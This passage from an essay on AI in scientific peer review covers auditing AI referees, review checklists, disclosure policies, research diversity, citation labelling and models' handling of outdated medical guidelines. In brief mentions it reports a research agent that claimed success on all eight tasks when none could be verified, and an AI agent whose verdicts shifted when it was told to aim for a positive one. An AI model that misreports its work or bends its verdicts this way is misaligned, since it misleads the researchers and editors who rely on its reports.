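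Different instructions help too. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37.3% when given 978 lines of detailed instructions. The AI agent Claude Code wrote 21 programs to check the astrophysics papers when it had detailed instructions, but none when it had the one-sentence request, although it had the same tools. An editor could therefore ask one system to check the calculations and another to check the cited papers.

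The reports will sometimes conflict, and averaging their scores would hide this. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three scores of 3, but the editor needs to find out whether the referee who gave the 1 has found a fatal flaw. One referee can also dominate a ranking based on average scores, if its scores vary more from paper to paper than the others' do. *Research Analysis*, an analyst's website, describes three AI referees whose average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on a six-point scale, and says the most generous one dominated the ranking. Generosity alone can't do this, because adding the same amount to every paper's score leaves the order unchanged.

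*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating criticism of a paper from the verdict on it. Before a referee's criticism could become a recommendation, someone else would have to check whether it was clear and supported by evidence. Authors could challenge it, and the record would show if an influential criticism later turned out to be poorly supported.

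These checks would require more work from people who are already scarce, so Wang and colleagues reserve them for judgements that could affect the decision. The checks would make unfair rejections less likely, but they would help less with errors that every referee misses, because there would be no criticism to check.

### Auditing an AI referee

Before relying on an AI referee, a journal should measure how often it catches serious flaws and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose the journal tests it on 100 papers with a planted flaw and 100 sound papers. If the referee flags 60 of the flawed papers and 30 of the sound ones, 60 of its 90 flags (67%) are correct.

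That figure would be misleading in practice, because half the papers in the test are flawed. If only 10% of real submissions have such a flaw, the same referee would produce these results for 1,000 submissions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 330 flags, or 18%, would be right. In general, if p is the share of submissions with a flaw, d is the share of flawed papers the referee flags and f is the share of sound papers it flags:

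share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A flagged paper has an 18% chance of being flawed, compared with 10% for all papers and 6% (40 of 670) for unflagged ones. A flag is therefore a good reason to look at a paper again but a poor reason to reject it. Specialists who checked only flagged papers would read 5.5 papers for each flawed one, instead of ten, but they would never see the 40 flawed papers that the AI missed.

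Because most submissions are sound, reducing false alarms can help more than finding more flaws. If the referee flagged 90% of flawed papers instead of 60%, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only to 25%. If it still flagged 60% of flawed papers but flagged only 5% of sound ones instead of 30%, that share would rise to 57%.

The test is also fairly small, so sampling error alone could put the true share of correct flags between about 14% and 24%. If the journal split the test evenly over five fields, each field would have only 20 flawed papers. Detecting 12 of them would be consistent with a true detection rate between 36% and 81%.

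Testing each field separately is still worthwhile, because results from one may not apply to another. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which had to open the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, several systems that did not open the cited papers performed about as well as theirs, probably because their training had covered the literature. Of the mathematical errors that the leading systems reported in unaltered papers, 30% were false alarms in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models made most of the judgements behind these figures, and a person checked only one paper's results, so specialists should repeat the test before journals rely on the exact figures.

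Baumann and colleagues would also require proof that authors can't easily manipulate the system. Their automated rewriting cost about 25 cents a paper, so a journal could afford to rewrite every paper in its test, adding no new evidence. The system should be just as likely to flag a flawed paper after the rewrite.

Hullman replies that no automated check that directs referees' attention can be entirely safe from manipulation. She would ask developers to state their assumptions and consider what each check would encourage authors to do. She is more comfortable with checks for invented references or missing data than with using preregistration or statistical significance as a measure of quality. The two positions are compatible, because a journal can reject systems that reward an easy change of style while accepting that authors will adapt to any check, sometimes in ways that help science,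 such as sharing working code.

One successful audit is not enough because, as Litvak notes, companies update some models without changing their names, and neither commercial tool in the test showed its version. Journals should therefore keep planting a few errors during normal use, with authors' consent, and repeat the full audit when the model or prompt changes.

### Checklists learned from past reviews

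A conference can also use AI to make a paper's acceptance depend less on which referees it happens to get. Liu and colleagues had a language model split old reviews into separate criticisms and keep those a reader could check against the paper. They then grouped similar criticisms into checklist questions. An AI fills in the checklist for each new paper, and the referees use it alongside their own reading.

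The questions can't be so general that they apply to almost any paper, such as "Are the comparisons adequate?", or so specific that they apply to very few, such as a question about one data set. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the level of detail at which two reviews of the same paper agreed most, after subtracting the agreement between reviews of different papers. About 100 questions worked best for both conferences they studied.

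A shared checklist makes referees' scores less variable, but it can also push them all in the same direction. If s² is the variance of one referee's score and b is the shared bias, the average squared error of n referees is:

error = s²/n + b²

In the researchers' simulation of NeurIPS, s² was 0.82 without a checklist and b was zero by definition. Their results with the checklist imply an s² of about 0.15 and a b² of about 0.06. The error for three referees therefore fell from 0.27 (0.82/3) to 0.11 (0.15/3 + 0.06). The checklist stopped helping at about ten referees, because averaging had already removed most of the luck. In the ICLR simulation, it stopped helping at five.

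The simulated referees were AI agents, but the checklist also helped people in a small study. Twenty participants ranked sets of three papers. They put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklist, which is hardly better than guessing, and 22% with it.

"Wrong" here means different from NeurIPS's ordering of the papers, and in the simulation the target was the average opinion of referees without a checklist. The evidence shows that a checklist helps a few referees predict what a larger group would think, not that it helps them catch errors the larger group would miss. Questions learned from old reviews may also draw referees' attention away from new kinds of error. Hullman, who co-wrote the study, warns elsewhere that authors tend to neglect whatever a check does not reward. Having referees form their own view before they see the checklist would reduce the risk of misdirecting their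 attention, but it wouldn't address this neglect by authors.

### Published reviews and disclosure

Publishing reviews lets outsiders check the referees. Researchers could measure AI use and similarity in ICLR reviews because the conference publishes them, whereas *USA Today* needed a freedom-of-information request to see the referee reports on the arsenic paper. Referees may fear retaliation from authors they criticise, but a journal can publish reports without naming the referees.

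Openness in peer review does not guarantee that reviews are careful. PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, expects people to write all its reviews. But Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, reports that some reviews appear to be undeclared AI work, and that some reviewers who declare their AI use publish several reviews in quick succession. PREreview wants a policy that makes AI use clear without being punitive.

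Disclosure of AI use would help an editor most if it included the model's name and what the model was used for, because two reports based on the same model should count for less than two independent ones. But disclosure depends on people being honest and on someone acting when they aren't. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, says that three journals recently asked him to review papers he considered substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each paper's disclosure was missing or incomplete, and the editors took no action when he told them. He identified the papers by their style, so he could be wrong about some of them, but his experience shows that a disclosure rule achieves little if editors won't investigate.

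Reviewers who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, because they can't tell whether the authors stand behind the claims. This saves scarce expert time but could deprive sound papers of review, especially those by authors who need help with English. The pledge acknowledges that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and calls for better long-term solutions.

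### What journals, funders and conferences allow

Journals have generally restricted AI use more for reviewers than for authors. *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025) explains that many journals forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to AI tools, because this could expose confidential work and make reviews less rigorous. Some publishers that restrict reviewers are exploring the use of AI tools themselves, because they can run them on systems that keep manuscripts private. The table shows how much the rules for reviewers vary.

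| Journal, publisher or conference | Reviewers' use of generative AI |
|---|---|
| *Science*, 2025 | Forbidden |
| PLOS and Wiley, 2025 | Limited uses, such as translating or editing their own comments |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Forbidden for the main reviewing tasks |
| ICLR 2026 | Allowed with disclosure |
| ICML 2026 | Forbidden, or allowed for understanding papers and polishing reviews, depending on the policy |

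Other organisations regulate different parts of the process. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add Refine.ink's assessments to their journals' submission process. According to Scholastica's *New Law Review AI Disclosure Feature*, participating law reviews will be able to collect authors' AI disclosures through a shared form from 2027 if they state their own rules. Smith (2025) reports in *Peer-review using AI* that the Directory of Open Access Journals rejected a journal that let a proprietary AI system choose reviewers without human oversight.

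Funders have also restricted reviewers' use of AI, mainly to protect confidentiality. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse or criticise grant applications. The National Science Foundation told its reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved.

ICML instead considered authors' preferences while still letting some reviewers use AI. But organisers must match papers with reviewers who accept the right policy, and Baumann and colleagues consider the rules impossible to enforce. Authors might also choose whichever policy they expect to be more lenient. Acceptance rates under the two policies were almost the same in ICML's trial, so authors have little reason to do this, but that could change if one policy became much better at catching errors.

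## Proposals for keeping inquiry varied and consensus open to revision

Better refereeing can't correct an error if nobody does the study that would expose it. Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett's *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) warns that AI could leave more of these studies undone and make the gaps harder to notice. In what they call a monoculture of knowing, the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the others. Scientists may then have an "illusion of exploratory breadth", believing they are testing every testable hypothesis when they are testing only those AI handles well. In a monoculture of knowers, AI replaces people with different backgrounds and training, and scientists wrongly believe that it has no standpoint.

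Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from before the AI boom for how AI could narrow science. When online studies became popular in the social sciences, questionnaires about people's own behaviour, which are easy to put online, became more common than direct measures of behaviour. The two researchers told Scientific American that many kinds of minds working on a problem are more likely to spot false assumptions, which is close to Longino's argument about criticism. Their paper explains how AI could have this narrowing effect but doesn't measure whether it has.

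### When variety is worth its cost

One objection to preserving variety is that science is supposed to converge. Variety is useful only while a field might still be wrong, and a field that has found the right answer should stop funding work on wrong ones. In simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, diversity sometimes fell because teams were adopting better strategies.

Suppose ten laboratories can each work on a leading theory or its only rival, and exactly one of the two is right. A laboratory working on the right theory has a 20% chance of finding decisive evidence within a year, and one working on the wrong theory has no chance. The table shows the chance that at least one laboratory finds such evidence.

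| Laboratories on the leading theory | Leading theory is 80% likely to be right | Leading theory is 95% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 85% |
| 8 | 74% | 81% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% |

With nine laboratories already working on the leading theory, a tenth adds little. It does more good working on the rival, unless the leading theory is more than about 88% likely to be right. An even split is wasteful in both columns of the table. But if the rival is right, ten laboratories working on the leading theory cannot discover this, while moving two of them to the rival gives a 36% chance of discovering it. A community that badly needs to know when it is wrong should therefore keep somewhat more variety than the table suggests.

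### Suggestions that differ between scientists

In simulations, advice fitted to each team helped under many conditions, while randomized advice helped only when problems split into separate parts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also fitted research ideas to individuals, in this case 95 real AI researchers, in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each researcher's biography and up to 15 publications, then summarised how their work had developed, what they had built and which problems they had left open. It proposed five ideas for each researcher and scored each idea's fit, meaning whether the researcher could carry it out, could judge the relevant literature and would learn something new.

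The system then picked one idea per researcher, using the score:

score = fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already picked for someone else

The system ranks an idea with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.5, which scores 0.66, above one with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.62. The table compares this method with simpler ones. In the table, similarity is how closely each researcher's idea matches the closest idea given to anyone else, averaged across researchers.

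| Method | Similarity | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One idea from a brief profile | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| One idea from a detailed profile | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Best-fitting of five ideas | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| One of five ideas, avoiding overlap | 0.608 | 0.773 |

Generating several ideas and then comparing them across researchers made the ideas less alike, whereas giving the model more detail about a researcher did not. A more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the best-fitting ideas more alike (0.689), so better models may not solve the problem by themselves.

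The fit scores are less convincing. When Sonnet rescored the same ideas, its top-scoring idea matched Haiku's for only 29 of the 95 researchers. Several ideas may have suited each person equally well, or the scores may have been too crude to separate them. Sixteen AI researchers compared sets of ideas without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the new system's sets more often than those from brief profiles for breadth, distinctness and quality. They did not judge fit, and nobody carried out the ideas.

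Using such a system across a field would also require one service to keep a record of what it had suggested to everyone, including competitors, and a fault in that service would affect them all. The system would treat a second laboratory's test of the same claim as wasteful, even when the field needs a replication. Funders could avoid this by marking some claims as worth testing twice.

Using several models is simpler but achieves less than one might expect, because models from different companies share many preferences. A laboratory that wants variety should choose models whose errors and suggestions overlap least. Messeri and Crockett recommend teams of people with different training and backgrounds. Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't forget the world outside the lab*, add that such teams should work on applied problems, where results that depend on controlled laboratory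 conditions are more likely to fail. This is a plausible way to expose a shared assumption, though their paper is a short commentary and not an experiment.

### Funding and instruments for new data

James Evans, one of the researchers who found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics, thinks the remedy must include new data. A University of Chicago summary calls for incentives to work in areas with little data and for AI designed to explore. It quotes the researchers as wanting AI that expands "sensory and experimental capacity" as well as cognitive capacity. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* suggests that scientists use predictive models to find observations the models did not predict.

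One reason to fund data-poor areas is that analysis alone can't correct an error that the existing data don't reveal. Redfield had to measure the arsenic bacterium's DNA, and doctors needed a randomized trial to learn what hormone therapy did to the heart. Another argument for this funding is that AI draws scientists towards abundant data, but this argument is weaker because publication records can't establish that AI has this effect.

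One drawback of looking for surprises is that many surprising observations are mistakes. A good model of biology would have flagged the arsenic bacterium's growth as extraordinary, but the likely cause was contaminated reagents. A funder that pays for searches like this should therefore also pay to repeat the surprising measurements. To test the approach, it could choose at random among equally promising proposals from areas with little data, then check years later whether the funded areas had revised more of their mistaken claims than the unfunded ones.

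### Search tools that find dissent

New data can't correct errors if readers never see them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared several AI tools with a manual review of 102 articles on the "Spanish plume", a flow of warm air from Spain that can bring thunderstorms to north-western Europe. The tools found recent articles more often than older ones, and some publishers' articles much more readily than others'. They also labelled as important many articles that mentioned the term only in passing.

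Models that cite from memory, by contrast, tend to favour older work. A single correction for age would help some tools and make others worse, so developers need to measure each tool's bias first. The study advises researchers to search separately for older work and to check a tool's search record to see where paywalls blocked access.

A search tool could surface dissent by reserving a few places in each answer for little-cited papers that directly test the claim. Picking little-cited papers at random would mostly add clutter. Longer reference lists might also help, since the models that Alemohammad and colleagues tested showed no detectable preference when citations were not limited. However, an author would still have to read the extra papers.

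### Labels for support and dispute

A tool can search for dissent more directly if the citations that dispute a paper are labelled. The citation index scite labels citations as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, checked how scite labelled references to retracted pharmacy papers in systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question. The index had labelled 98 of the 324 references.

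| Label | scite | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

The definitions explain some of the gap. The human readers counted a reference as contrasting if the review noted the retraction, and as supporting if the review included the paper's results without serious criticism. A program that reads only the sentences around a citation could reasonably label both "mentioning". A more basic problem is that more than two-thirds of the references had no label, often because scite lacked the full text.

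Newer systems seem much better. In *Reading Between the Citations*, Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026) had a language model read every paragraph in which one paper discussed another, across 127 papers on a problem in computer vision, and it produced 8,260 labelled links. On a sample of 150, its agreement with a human check was between 0.81 and 0.90 for each label, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues report 0.60 for the model that labelled citations in their experiment, but the two studies used different labels and papers, so these figures can't show that one system is better.

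How a citation classifier defines "contrasting" matters as much as how accurately it applies the label. Bakker and colleagues quote scite's own count that 0.8% of citation statements are contrasting. Liu and colleagues use a broader label that includes comparisons with rival methods, and it covered 19% of human-written citations. Someone who wants to know whether a claim is false needs a narrower label than that, and Ding and colleagues sensibly separate critiques from comparisons of performance.

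Narrow labels are harder to get right because disputes are rare. If eight in 1,000 citations dispute a claim, a tool that mislabels 1% of the others as disputes will produce about ten false disputes, more than the eight real ones. Each label should therefore link to the passage it is based on, so that readers can check it in seconds. For the arsenic paper, such links would have led readers to the critical comments and the failed replications.

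### Notices and updated reviews

An AI system should look up whether a paper has been retracted instead of relying on what its model learned in training. When the models that Thelwall tested correctly identified a paper as retracted and gave detailed reasons, the reasons were usually wrong. In an earlier study, described in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, ChatGPT judged claims from retracted papers to be at least partly true, or consistent with research, almost two-thirds of the time, and called only 1% false. Some of the claims may have been true, since a retraction doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is false.

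Searching the web doesn't guarantee a consistent answer either. Labenbacher and colleagues asked each tool every question twice, and the search tool Consensus's two answers received different marks on 19 of 75 questions. A direct check against a retraction database would give the same result each time. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Elicit removes papers that a scholarly catalogue lists as retracted. A visible warning would be more useful to a reader who has already seen the claim elsewhere, because removing the paper also hides the retraction.

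Replications need a different kind of notice, since a failed replication doesn't cancel the original study. The notice should identify the claim the new study tested and give both studies' estimates and sample sizes, so that readers can judge which result is stronger. Matching the replication to the right claim is the hard part, because a paper may make ten claims, and a replication that contradicts one shouldn't cast doubt on the rest.

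Review articles can weigh such results, but they go out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) examined reviews by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once and changed its verdict on 512 of them, or a third. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 the evidence suggested a possible small benefit.

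The most common change, 237 of the 512, was of this kind, from too little evidence to a definite answer. In the other 275, Cochrane withdrew or reversed a definite verdict, so frequent updates could correct mistakes as well as fill gaps. AI could look for new studies and draft the changes, making it much cheaper to produce "living" reviews, which are updated as evidence arrives. An editor should still approve any change of verdict, because one misread trial could otherwise alter advice that many readers and other AI systems rely on. Keeping every dated version would let outsiders see when and why the verdict changed.

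### Deciding what would count as support

Scientists can also protect a conclusion through preregistration, which means recording their hypothesis and planned analysis before they have any results. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that preregistration and formal modelling expose the limits of what scientists understand. In a registered report, referees also assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Referees can then object while there is still time to change the study, and authors gain nothing by steering an AI agent towards a positive verdict. Simply instructing Claude Code to aim for a positive verdict had a large effect on its verdicts.

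AI makes preregistration less reliable when the data already exist. An author could have an agent run many analyses, then "preregister" the one with the best result. If there is no real effect, 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a data archive had held back part of the data, the chosen test would have only a 5% chance of producing a false positive on that part. Journals that accept registered reports based on existing data should therefore require either held-back data or a trustworthy record of who had access to the data.

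When researchers commit to a plan, they also commit to any mistaken assumption in it. Independent analyses are a good complement because they show whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. The analysts should include people as well as several models, and none should see the others' results before finishing. The journal should then publish all the results and apply the decision rule from the original plan. Otherwise, authors could pick favourable results from the alternative analyses.

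### Keeping up with cheap hypotheses

Many scientists already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and faster testing may not shrink it. Suppose a field proposes 100 hypotheses a year and can test 80. If AI doubles the proposals and increases testing by half, the field will test 120 a year but leave 80 untested, up from 20. An untested hypothesis does little harm until people rely on it, so funders could give priority to testing claims that a treatment, a policy or much later research depends on.

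AI can help most with reproduction, which means repeating an analysis with the original data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports success in social science, but results elsewhere are worse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies involving language models, in which none of the studies with runnable code were fully reproduced. It also cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the claims could be verified. An agent's claim to have reproduced a result therefore needs to come with a record that others can check.

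Failed replications are also hard to interpret. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday that replicated claims from a number of papers but failed to replicate several results that its developers are confident in. The developers say they do not treat its failures as evidence against the original papers. A journal that did would burden careful authors whose methods were difficult for the agent.

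Replication with new data is even harder. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. As in a real replication, the agents are not given the new data. The benchmark awards partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints, which helps show where an attempt went wrong. Agents can find existing data sets, but when no suitable data exist, someone has to recruit participants or run a laboratory.

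AI might help choose which studies to replicate. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) had language models answer as if they were participants in published experiments. The simulated answers rarely reproduced findings that had failed to replicate with people, and reproduced some of those that had replicated. Such simulations could help rank studies for replication, but they shouldn't replace it. Models learn from what people have written, so the simulated participants may be least reliable when people behave in ways nobody expected. Funders should also support replications of a few randomly chosen studies, including some the models rate as likely to replicate.

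### A test of responsiveness

All these remedies should help accepted opinion follow the evidence, and researchers could measure directly whether it does. They would start with claims that strong new evidence overturned, and have specialists date that evidence without seeing the summaries being tested. They would then collect human review articles and AI summaries from before and after that date. Readers who did not know which were which would record whether each one presented the old claim as accepted.

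The test also needs claims that survived a serious challenge. Without them, a system that dropped every claim at the first criticism would get a perfect score. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 overturned claims and 100 that survived.

| | Human reviews | AI without search | AI with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned claims still accepted after one year | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| After three years | 40 | 80 | 25 |
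| After five years | 20 | 60 | 22 |
| Surviving claims wrongly rejected after one year | 5 | 3 | 15 |

One measure of delay is the time until only half of the overturned claims are still accepted. If the share falls steadily between measurements, this takes about two years and four months for human reviews and more than five years for the AI without search. It takes less than a year for the AI with search, which accepts only 40 percent of the claims by the one-year mark. Yet after five years, the AI with search is no better than the human reviews. Ranking systems by delay can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the share of overturned claims they still accept.

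The last row can change which of the two makes fewer errors. After one year, the AI with search is wrong about 55 of the 200 claims (40 + 15) and the human reviews about 75 (70 + 5). But if nine challenged claims survived for every one overturned, then out of 1,000 challenged claims the AI would be wrong about 175 (40 + 135) and the human reviews about 115 (70 + 45). Responding quickly to new evidence is an advantage only when combined with good judgement about which evidence is strong.

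### Studies that come close

Medicine has the best evidence so far, because its reviews and guidelines have dated versions. Vladika and colleagues asked eight models, all now old, about the 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict. Without access to sources, the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give it 33% of the time, so most of the models favored outdated verdicts only slightly, if at all.

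In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues provide better evidence of such attachment. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between versions of a guideline. Each offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time. Its wrong answers were often the outdated advice, which it chose 15.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the other wrong answers.

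The models were also less accurate on newer guidelines, and this decline was gradual instead of a sharp drop when their training data ended. The researchers suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training data because more people have cited them. If so, a correction could remain poorly known for years after it enters the data. Giving models search tools changed the results by −3% to 14%, so search was only a partial remedy.

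In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical guidelines, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included every relevant part of the change in only 77.9%.

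In a closer study of a small model, Qwen3-4B, 41.5% of responses failed to incorporate the revision fully, while only 5.9% retained outdated content, so retaining the old advice was not the main reason for this gap. Common faults included omitting an important condition or giving the wrong strength of recommendation. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but did not significantly improve full incorporation. An AI judge made most of these assessments, but two clinicians who checked 300 responses, chosen to include more difficult cases, also found a large gap.

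These results suggest that current models usually change their answer when they receive the right evidence, but may not find it or may lose its details. They don't show how AI compares with people, because none of the three studies put human reviews through the same test. The studies also didn't measure delay from the date of the new evidence, and a guideline may appear years after the decisive trial. Many guideline revisions add new advice without correcting an error. Additions made up 541 of the 1,709 changes in Zeng and colleagues' collection.

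Researchers could begin a fuller test with the Cochrane questions, keeping only those on which new evidence overturned a definite verdict. They would need archived AI models or summaries saved at the time, because asking a current model to imagine an earlier year doesn't work well. In Guan and colleagues' study, models were only about a quarter to a half as accurate when asked what older guidelines had recommended as when asked about current advice. Many review authors now use AI to search and summarise, so comparing AI with recent human reviews would partly compare AI with itself.
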